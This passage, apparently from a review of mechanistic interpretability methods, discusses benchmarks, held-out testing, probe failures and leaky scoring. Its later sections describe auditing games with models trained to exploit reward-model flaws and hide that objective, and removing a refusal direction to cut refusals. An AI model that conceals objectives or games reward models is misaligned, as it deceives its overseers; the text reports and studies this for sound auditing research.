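Papers that introduce a way of finding circuits usually test it on one or two tasks and one or two models. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) created *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, to compare methods more fairly. Its main tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. It uses GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, as well as a model the team trained to have a known IOI circuit. Researchers submit their results for scoring on private test data, which for IOI includes names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

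To avoid depending on one choice of circuit size, the benchmark measures faithfulness for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. Its main measure of error is

$$\mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right| dk$$

where $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of a circuit containing a share $k$ of the edges, and 1 is a perfect match with the model. On IOI in GPT-2 small, random circuits had an error of 0.75 and edge attribution patching had one of 0.03. Hanna and colleagues' version did best on average across the benchmark.

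In the model with a known circuit, the best method ranked a true edge above a false one 81% of the time, compared with 44% for random scores. Exact patching, which is slower, did so only 28% of the time, although it had the lowest error on IOI in GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it may have done poorly because they had to use fewer examples, and because measuring edges one at a time may not predict the effect of changing many together.

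The error score barely reflects how faithful circuits are at the small sizes that researchers most want to interpret. Hanna and colleagues, for example, were looking for circuits with 1% to 2% of the edges. Circuits with less than 1% of the edges take up only 1% of the range of sizes that the score covers. A method whose circuits had zero faithfulness up to 1% of the edges and perfect faithfulness from 2% onwards would have an error of about 0.015, better than nearly every published score on IOI in GPT-2 small.

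Coverage is also uneven. The circuit results cover 11 combinations of task and model. Only IOI has results for all four ordinary models, and only Llama has results for every task, partly because IOI is the only one of the tasks GPT-2 small can do. The benchmark is much broader than a single case study, but it is better evidence about search methods than about how language models in general do arithmetic or answer science questions.

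The benchmark also compares ways to locate a concept in a network. In Gemma-2, researchers tried to change which position in a list of options the model treated as the right answer. In the best layer, interventions on ordinary activation values gave the predicted answer 84% of the time, compared with 65% for sparse autoencoder features. No method found good evidence that the models store whether to carry a one when they add, and the results for Gemma-2 were no better than chance. A researcher looking for one good demonstration might never have published these negative results.

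*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. Three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. One team recalculated each edge's score on resampled data and removed edges whose effects kept changing sign. With two other changes to how it selected edges, the team mostly matched or slightly improved on the strongest existing methods. But on multiple-choice questions with Llama, its error was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for Hanna and colleagues' method. That task had only 110 training examples and 50 private test examples, so researchers need more data before drawing conclusions from such differences.

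### Would large scans trade understanding for reliability?

GWAS produced reliable associations much faster than geneticists could explain them. According to *FORGEdb*, the main catalogue of GWAS results listed more than 232,000 variants associated with over 3,000 diseases and traits by the end of 2022, but researchers had not carefully studied most of the genomic regions involved. *Translation of genome-wide association study* estimates that over 90% of reported variants lie outside the parts of genes that code for proteins. Because people inherit neighbouring variants together, an association alone can't show which variant matters or which gene it affects. *Functional Annotation of Alzheimer's Disease-Associated SNPs Based on Three-Dimensional Chromatin Structure* adds that the affected gene may not be the one nearest the variant.

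Geneticists have made progress on this problem. *Expanded Chromatin Accessibility Mapping Explains Genetic Variation Associated with Complex Traits* reports that about 40% to 60% of associated regions seem to coincide with known differences in gene activity, which suggests how those regions might affect a trait. Loos (2020), in *15 years of genome-wide association studies and no signs of slowing down*, argues that researchers are increasingly using the associations to learn new biology and improve care. But finding the mechanism behind an association still takes much longer than finding the association.

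Network scans partly avoid this difficulty because patching changes one edge at a time. But a reliable list of 400 edges isn't an explanation either, because somebody still has to work out what each part does. Large scans would produce far more parts than people could study by hand.

AI agents might do much of that work. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 84 circuits with 163 components. The circuits came from small networks trained to follow known programs, so the right explanations were available. An agent observed a component, proposed what it did, and wrote code to test the idea by changing activations. If the test failed, the agent tried another idea. The team left out IOI because the agents might have remembered the published answer.

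The agents used four language models. They assigned each component to the right one of five broad roles 67% to 79% of the time. Always choosing the most common role would have been right 44% of the time. Detailed descriptions were harder, with average scores from 0.25 to 0.59 out of 1. The stronger models usually started with sensible hypotheses but then wrote incomplete tests or code that didn't run.

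These circuits were also tiny, averaging about two components. If an agent identifies each component's role correctly 79% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get every role right in a ten-component circuit only about 9% of the time. In a trial on a ten-component arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B, the better of two models explained eight components correctly. Stronger models have since come out and may score higher.

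At first, large scans would probably detect effects faster than researchers could explain them. That is still better than having a detailed explanation of a part that doesn't matter, as many candidate gene researchers did. The gap is also easier to close than in genetics, because an agent can test a new explanation of an edge in minutes, while geneticists may need years of laboratory work to explain a variant.

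## What should be held back to test a finding?

A fresh set of prompts from the same template is a weak test, because anything misleading about the template will be in the new prompts too. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, using sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes from the fourth layer onwards were nearly perfect on new sentences of this kind. But between layers 4 and 10, the probes got negated sentences, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia," almost completely backwards, rating the false ones as truer than the true ones.

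A probe that detected only whether a city and a country belong together would be right about "Paris is in France" and wrong about "Paris is not in France". Testing it on a million more sentences without the word "not" would never expose the mistake. Probes from the middle layers worked on the negated sentences, but probes from the early layers had looked just as good on the original sentences, so only the negated ones could show the difference.

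### What each test can refute

A held-out test can refute a claim only by changing something that shouldn't matter if the claim is true. The tests below form a rough ladder, from small changes in the data to a change of researcher:

| What changes | Example | Claim the test can refute |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The same questions, paraphrased | The finding is about meaning, not particular words |
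| Template | Negated sentences, or a conversation instead of a single question | The finding is about the task, not the layout of the prompt |
| Domain | Novels instead of Wikipedia | The component does the same job in other subjects and kinds of text |
| Training run | The same design, trained again from other random weights | This kind of training reliably produces the mechanism |
| Model family | Models from other developers | Language models in general work this way |
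| Analyst | Someone who makes their own choices without seeing the first analysis | The conclusion doesn't depend on who did the analysis |

A claim only has to pass tests within its scope, so a failure in Llama doesn't count against a claim about GPT-2 small alone. A finding can also pass a test high on the ladder and still fail a lower one. For example, a direction could work in ten model families on one template and fail in all ten on another. The preregistered study of sign errors used new solutions to the same two kinds of maths problem, so it could rule out luck in the first sample but couldn't show that the result applied to other kinds of problem.

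### A neuron with three meanings

The best-known failure of this kind involves a neuron in BERT. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the model's last layer. The top sentences from a set of 164,246 Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia were about historical events and began with a date, and those from a collection of novels described characters taking something out of a pocket, coat or case.

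Anyone who had seen only the Quora results could have tested the "song" label on thousands of new Quora questions and confirmed it. The neuron wasn't unusual, since the team chose 25 neurons at random and found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across four datasets.

The annotators didn't know which sets of ten sentences had most strongly activated a neuron and which the team had drawn at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets, compared with 14% of the random sets. But when the team replaced the neurons with random directions in the activations, both annotators found a pattern in 82% of the sets. As with the null models discussed earlier, this comparison shows that a clear pattern was poor evidence that a neuron had a meaning.

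Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the patterns partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, and each dataset occupies its own region. The ten most extreme sentences in any direction therefore often come from one cluster and share a topic, even if the direction means nothing. The annotators were another source of error. The average number of patterns they reported per direction ranged from 0.56 for one annotator to 1.6 for another, which is a good reason to have a second analyst.

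Some directions did have a consistent relationship with particular words. The team checked pairs of neurons and words, and in any one dataset, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily with the neuron's activation for 23% to 30% of pairs. The trend ran in the same direction in all four datasets for only about 1.6% of pairs, but that is still far more than chance would produce. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, a 2024 paper, argues that neurons that predict one particular next word may escape the illusion because they serve the same function in any context. That is plausible but also needs testing on several datasets.

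### Recent tests on new data

Researchers often change several things at once, so when a probe fails on a new dataset it is hard to tell why. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) changed one thing at a time. They used probes in four open models to recognise correct answers to American medical exam questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had rewritten 500 questions in four styles: a textbook, a patient, a clinical note and casual internet writing. The team trained the probes on the textbook versions of 400 questions and tested them on the other 100.

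The score was the chance that a probe rated a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. The average on new textbook questions was 0.775.

| What changed | Average drop in score |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Writing style | 0.10 |
| Exam questions from a general benchmark, MMLU | 0.12 |
| Exam questions from an Indian entrance exam, MedMCQA | 0.21 |

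A drop of 0.21 removes about three-quarters of the probe's advantage over guessing. The layout of the questions doesn't seem to be the cause, since the score was 0.559 after the team rewrote 100 of the Indian questions in the American format, compared with 0.561 before. Mishra and colleagues suspect the way the exam's wrong answers were written, but they inferred this by elimination and didn't test it. Testing only on the MMLU questions would have made the probe look much more robust than it is, so one new dataset isn't enough.

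Probes can also do poorly on other kinds of data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes performed poorly on long inputs and multi-turn conversations. Google DeepMind's SAE probes had earlier done worse on unfamiliar jailbreaks.

Steering sometimes still works after a much larger change, such as a switch to a different model. In *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026), researchers steered a Mistral model with an average of refusal directions from other models, using no labelled examples from Mistral. At the highest steering strength, Mistral's refusal rate rose from 33% to 65% on JailbreakBench, a set of test requests, and from 86% to 100% on XSTest, another set.

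But a random direction of the same strength also raised the refusal rate on JailbreakBench, to 47%, and pushing the opposite way along it raised the rate to 40%. Some of the increase may come from disturbing the model in any direction. The drop in refusals when pushing the opposite way along the averaged direction is better evidence. This lowered refusals on JailbreakBench to 22%, while the random direction never lowered them there. On XSTest, the averaged direction lowered refusals to 53%, and the random one lowered them only to 82%.

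### How held-out tests leak

A test leaks when information about its answers reaches the researcher, the method or the scorer by a route unrelated to the finding. The simplest leak is an item that appears in both the training and the test data. If a probe is trained on a medical question with its correct answer and tested on the same question with the wrong answer, half of the test problem was already in its training data. Mishra's team therefore kept both answers to a question in the same set.

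Using the test data to choose settings is another leak. Suppose a researcher tries 20 useless probes on the same 200 prompts, half true and half false. Each will be right about 50% of the time, but the best of the 20 will score about 57% on average. Mishra's team used each writing style's test data to choose the best layer to report for that style. They also tried other ways of choosing the layer, and the average drop from a change of style ranged from 0.08 to 0.16. At 0.16, a new style would have lowered the probes' scores more than the new questions from MMLU did.

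The way test data is built can also reveal the answer. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found this problem in the automated scoring of explanations for SAE features. In one common test, which Heap and colleagues also used, a language model judges whether the marked tokens in a short text fit the explanation. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAE features, stores the results of many such tests.

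Most of the texts on which a feature was active were 17 tokens long, and the software had cut them to put the strongest activation in the middle. In 91% of them, the strongest activation was on the ninth token. Chen tried a rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked, without using the explanation. Over 1,001 stored tests of 500 features in GPT-2 small, the rule scored 0.979, where guessing would score 0.5. The language models that had read the explanations scored 0.838.

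Neuronpedia hadn't stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software's code. If the software had instead placed the marks on inactive texts at random positions, the rule would have scored 0.880, which isn't clearly better than the language models. But a second rule, which only counts the marks and so doesn't depend on their positions, scored 0.969. Longer texts with the peak at any position didn't solve the problem. In a small set of newer tests on a Gemma model, the ninth-token rule no longer applied and a similar rule about the centre scored 0.552, but counting marks still scored 0.981.

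Chen also found that delphi, a popular open-source tool for explaining features, uses the same random seed to draw the examples for writing an explanation and those for testing it. As a result, 10 of the 50 test examples for each feature were ones the explainer had already seen. Hypothetically, if an explanation fits 95% of the examples it was based on and 70% of new ones, this overlap would raise its score from 70% to 75%.

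None of this shows that the language models used the shortcuts. In the 16 cases per model where the position of the marks pointed to the wrong answer, the models rarely followed it. The published rankings of features may also be roughly right. When Chen rescored 49 features with a commercial model, using text cut at random places, the old and new scores had a rank correlation of 0.73. The average score fell from 0.478 to 0.331, though the new texts also differed in length.

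A scorer trained on such data is more likely to exploit its quirks. Chen trained a small model on the stored texts, and a version that was given no explanations did 83% as well as the full version. On naturally cut text, the full version's score fell by 63%.

Chen's remedy is to report each score beside the best score that any rule can get without reading the explanation. On the naturally cut texts, the best rule based on position scored 0.015, and the commercial model scored 0.013 with shuffled explanations. The model scored 0.331 with the real explanations, which is therefore good evidence that it used them. A new sample from Neuronpedia's original process would have had the same flaw as the old one.

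### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by building a network whose mechanism they already know, then checking whether a method finds it. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) contains 86 small networks with planted circuits. Earlier researchers had compiled programs directly into a network's weights, but most of those weights are zero, unlike those of a network trained on data.

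Gupta's team instead trained the network to meet three goals. It had to give the right answers. When the team replaced the value of a part inside the planned circuit with its value from another input, the output had to change as it would in the original program. When they did the same to a part outside the circuit, the output had to stay the same. Without the third goal, parts outside the circuit ended up affecting the output, so the known answer would have been wrong.

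The search method ACDC and another method, subnetwork probing, did about equally well in earlier tests against circuits that people had found by hand. But ACDC was clearly better on 16 of the planted circuits (p ≈ 0.0004).

A method could fail on Gupta and colleagues' benchmark because of how the team planted the circuit, and still work on an ordinary network. Their training made the networks' gradients very small, which may explain why some gradient-based methods did badly. So the benchmark is not quite the worst-case check they describe, where a method that fails on such tiny networks is unlikely to work on large ones.

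### Looking for a hidden objective

In 2025 Anthropic ran an auditing game with a much larger model. Its researchers trained the model to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Part of the training used synthetic documents describing 52 supposed flaws, such as giving higher scores to answers with needless decimal places. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found it.

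A blind search is a severe test of the auditors because they don't know the expected answer, so they can't keep adjusting their methods until they get it. But three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. The teams could also use several kinds of tool, so a team's success doesn't show that interpretability was responsible.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model using Llama 3.3 70B and released it publicly. Some of them had worked on the original. Like the original team, they left five of the flaws out of the later training, and the new model exploited those too. This suggests it had learned a general objective rather than a list of habits.

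The replication rebuilt the model but didn't repeat the game, so it can't show whether new teams would succeed. In the original study, asking the model to write the user's next message revealed information about its flaws in 1.2% of samples, and having it continue a text about "the assistant" did so in 11.4%. In the new model, both rates were close to zero after concealment training.

The researchers found an SAE feature that activated when the model exploited many of the flaws. In the ordinary version of Llama, the same feature responded mainly to technical writing, including chemistry. The researchers knew the objective when they found the feature, and they write that they aren't sure it would have helped a blind team.

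*AuditBench* replaced the human teams with an AI agent, so the game could be repeated many times. Its 56 models cover 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. The agent made ten guesses per attempt, and its success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. It averaged 51% on models that learned the behaviour from documents about it and had the weaker concealment training, but 22% on models that learned from examples of the behaviour and had the stronger concealment training. Tools for examining the model's internals raised success from 40% to 47% on the first group and slightly lowered it on the second.

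AuditBench highlights a case in which SAEs helped the agent discover a model's opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, versus 1 of 16 without them. Some of the other tools succeeded in 14 or 15 attempts. However, the team had used that behaviour and type of model while developing its tools, so the SAE result wasn't held out.

### Are planted mechanisms too easy to find?

Planted behaviours may leave clues that natural ones don't. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models that researchers had given unusual traits through narrow extra training. The team compared each model's activations before and after this training, using only the first few tokens of unrelated web text. The difference often revealed what the training was about. For example, when the team added the difference to the activations of a model trained on false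 facts about baking cakes and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about baking.

Compared with agents that could only chat with the models, an AI agent that saw these differences was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training and over 30 times better at identifying the details. Mixing ordinary text into the extra training mostly removed the traces, although in some cases the model then learned the planted trait less well.

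This is a strong objection to treating success on planted models as proof that a method works. A trait that a model learns gradually from trillions of words may leave no such trace, and auditors of a new model may have no earlier version to compare. Planting can also make the search harder, as with InterpBench's tiny gradients or a model trained to conceal its objective. The best response is to plant mechanisms in several ways, as *AuditBench* did, and to trust a method only if it works on most of them. The method still has to be tested on natural mechanisms, for which nobody knows the right answer in advance.

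### A worked example: a refusal direction

Suppose a researcher claims that one direction in a chat model controls refusal. They found it by subtracting the model's average activations on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. All the requests began "How do I", and the harmful ones were about weapons and drugs. Removing the direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 90% to 10%.

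Before testing, the researcher sets one pass mark for all the removal tests. Removing the direction must cut refusals by at least 40 percentage points, which is half the original effect, and by more than removing any of 100 random directions does. The model's answers must also make sense, because gibberish would otherwise count as not refusing.

| What changes | Test | Result that would sink the claim |
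|---|---|---|
| Wording | The same requests in slang, with typos and without obvious words such as "bomb" | Removal misses the pass mark, so the direction probably tracks particular words |
| Template | Harmful requests inside stories and long conversations, plus harmless ones such as "How do I kill a Python process?" | Removal misses the pass mark, or the direction is as active on the harmless requests that the model answers as on those it refuses |
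| Domain | Requests about fraud and hacking | Removal still works for weapons and drugs but misses the pass mark here |
| Training run | Five copies of the model, with the safety training repeated from different random seeds | Removal passes in fewer than four copies |
| Model family | Six models from different developers | Removal passes in fewer than five models |
| Analyst | Two other teams each receive the direction among nine random ones, without labels, and write their own prompts | Either team picks the wrong direction, or decides that the right one controls something else, such as the length of answers |

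For the new training runs and model families, the researcher has to repeat the method for finding the direction instead of reusing the direction, because the same direction may mean something different in another network. Repeating only the safety training leaves the rest of the training unchanged, so passing this test wouldn't show that a model trained from scratch would develop the same direction. In the last test, two teams guessing at random would both pick the right direction only 1% of the time.

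With 200 requests in each removal test, the researcher could measure a refusal rate to within about 7 percentage points. This assumes the requests are fairly independent, so ten requests from each of 20 templates would be better than 200 from one.

A failed test usually narrows the claim rather than refuting it. If removing the direction works for weapons and drugs but not for fraud, the direction may still control refusals about physical danger, and the researcher should rename it. If removal works in only one model family, the claim can still hold for that family. Failure on reworded requests is much worse, because the direction may be tied only to a few alarming words and not to refusal in general.

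Each set of test requests works only once. If the direction fails on requests about fraud and the researcher uses them to rebuild it, those requests become part of the search. The new version then needs a test on a subject nobody has tried, such as stalking, preferably with requests that another group has written and kept private.
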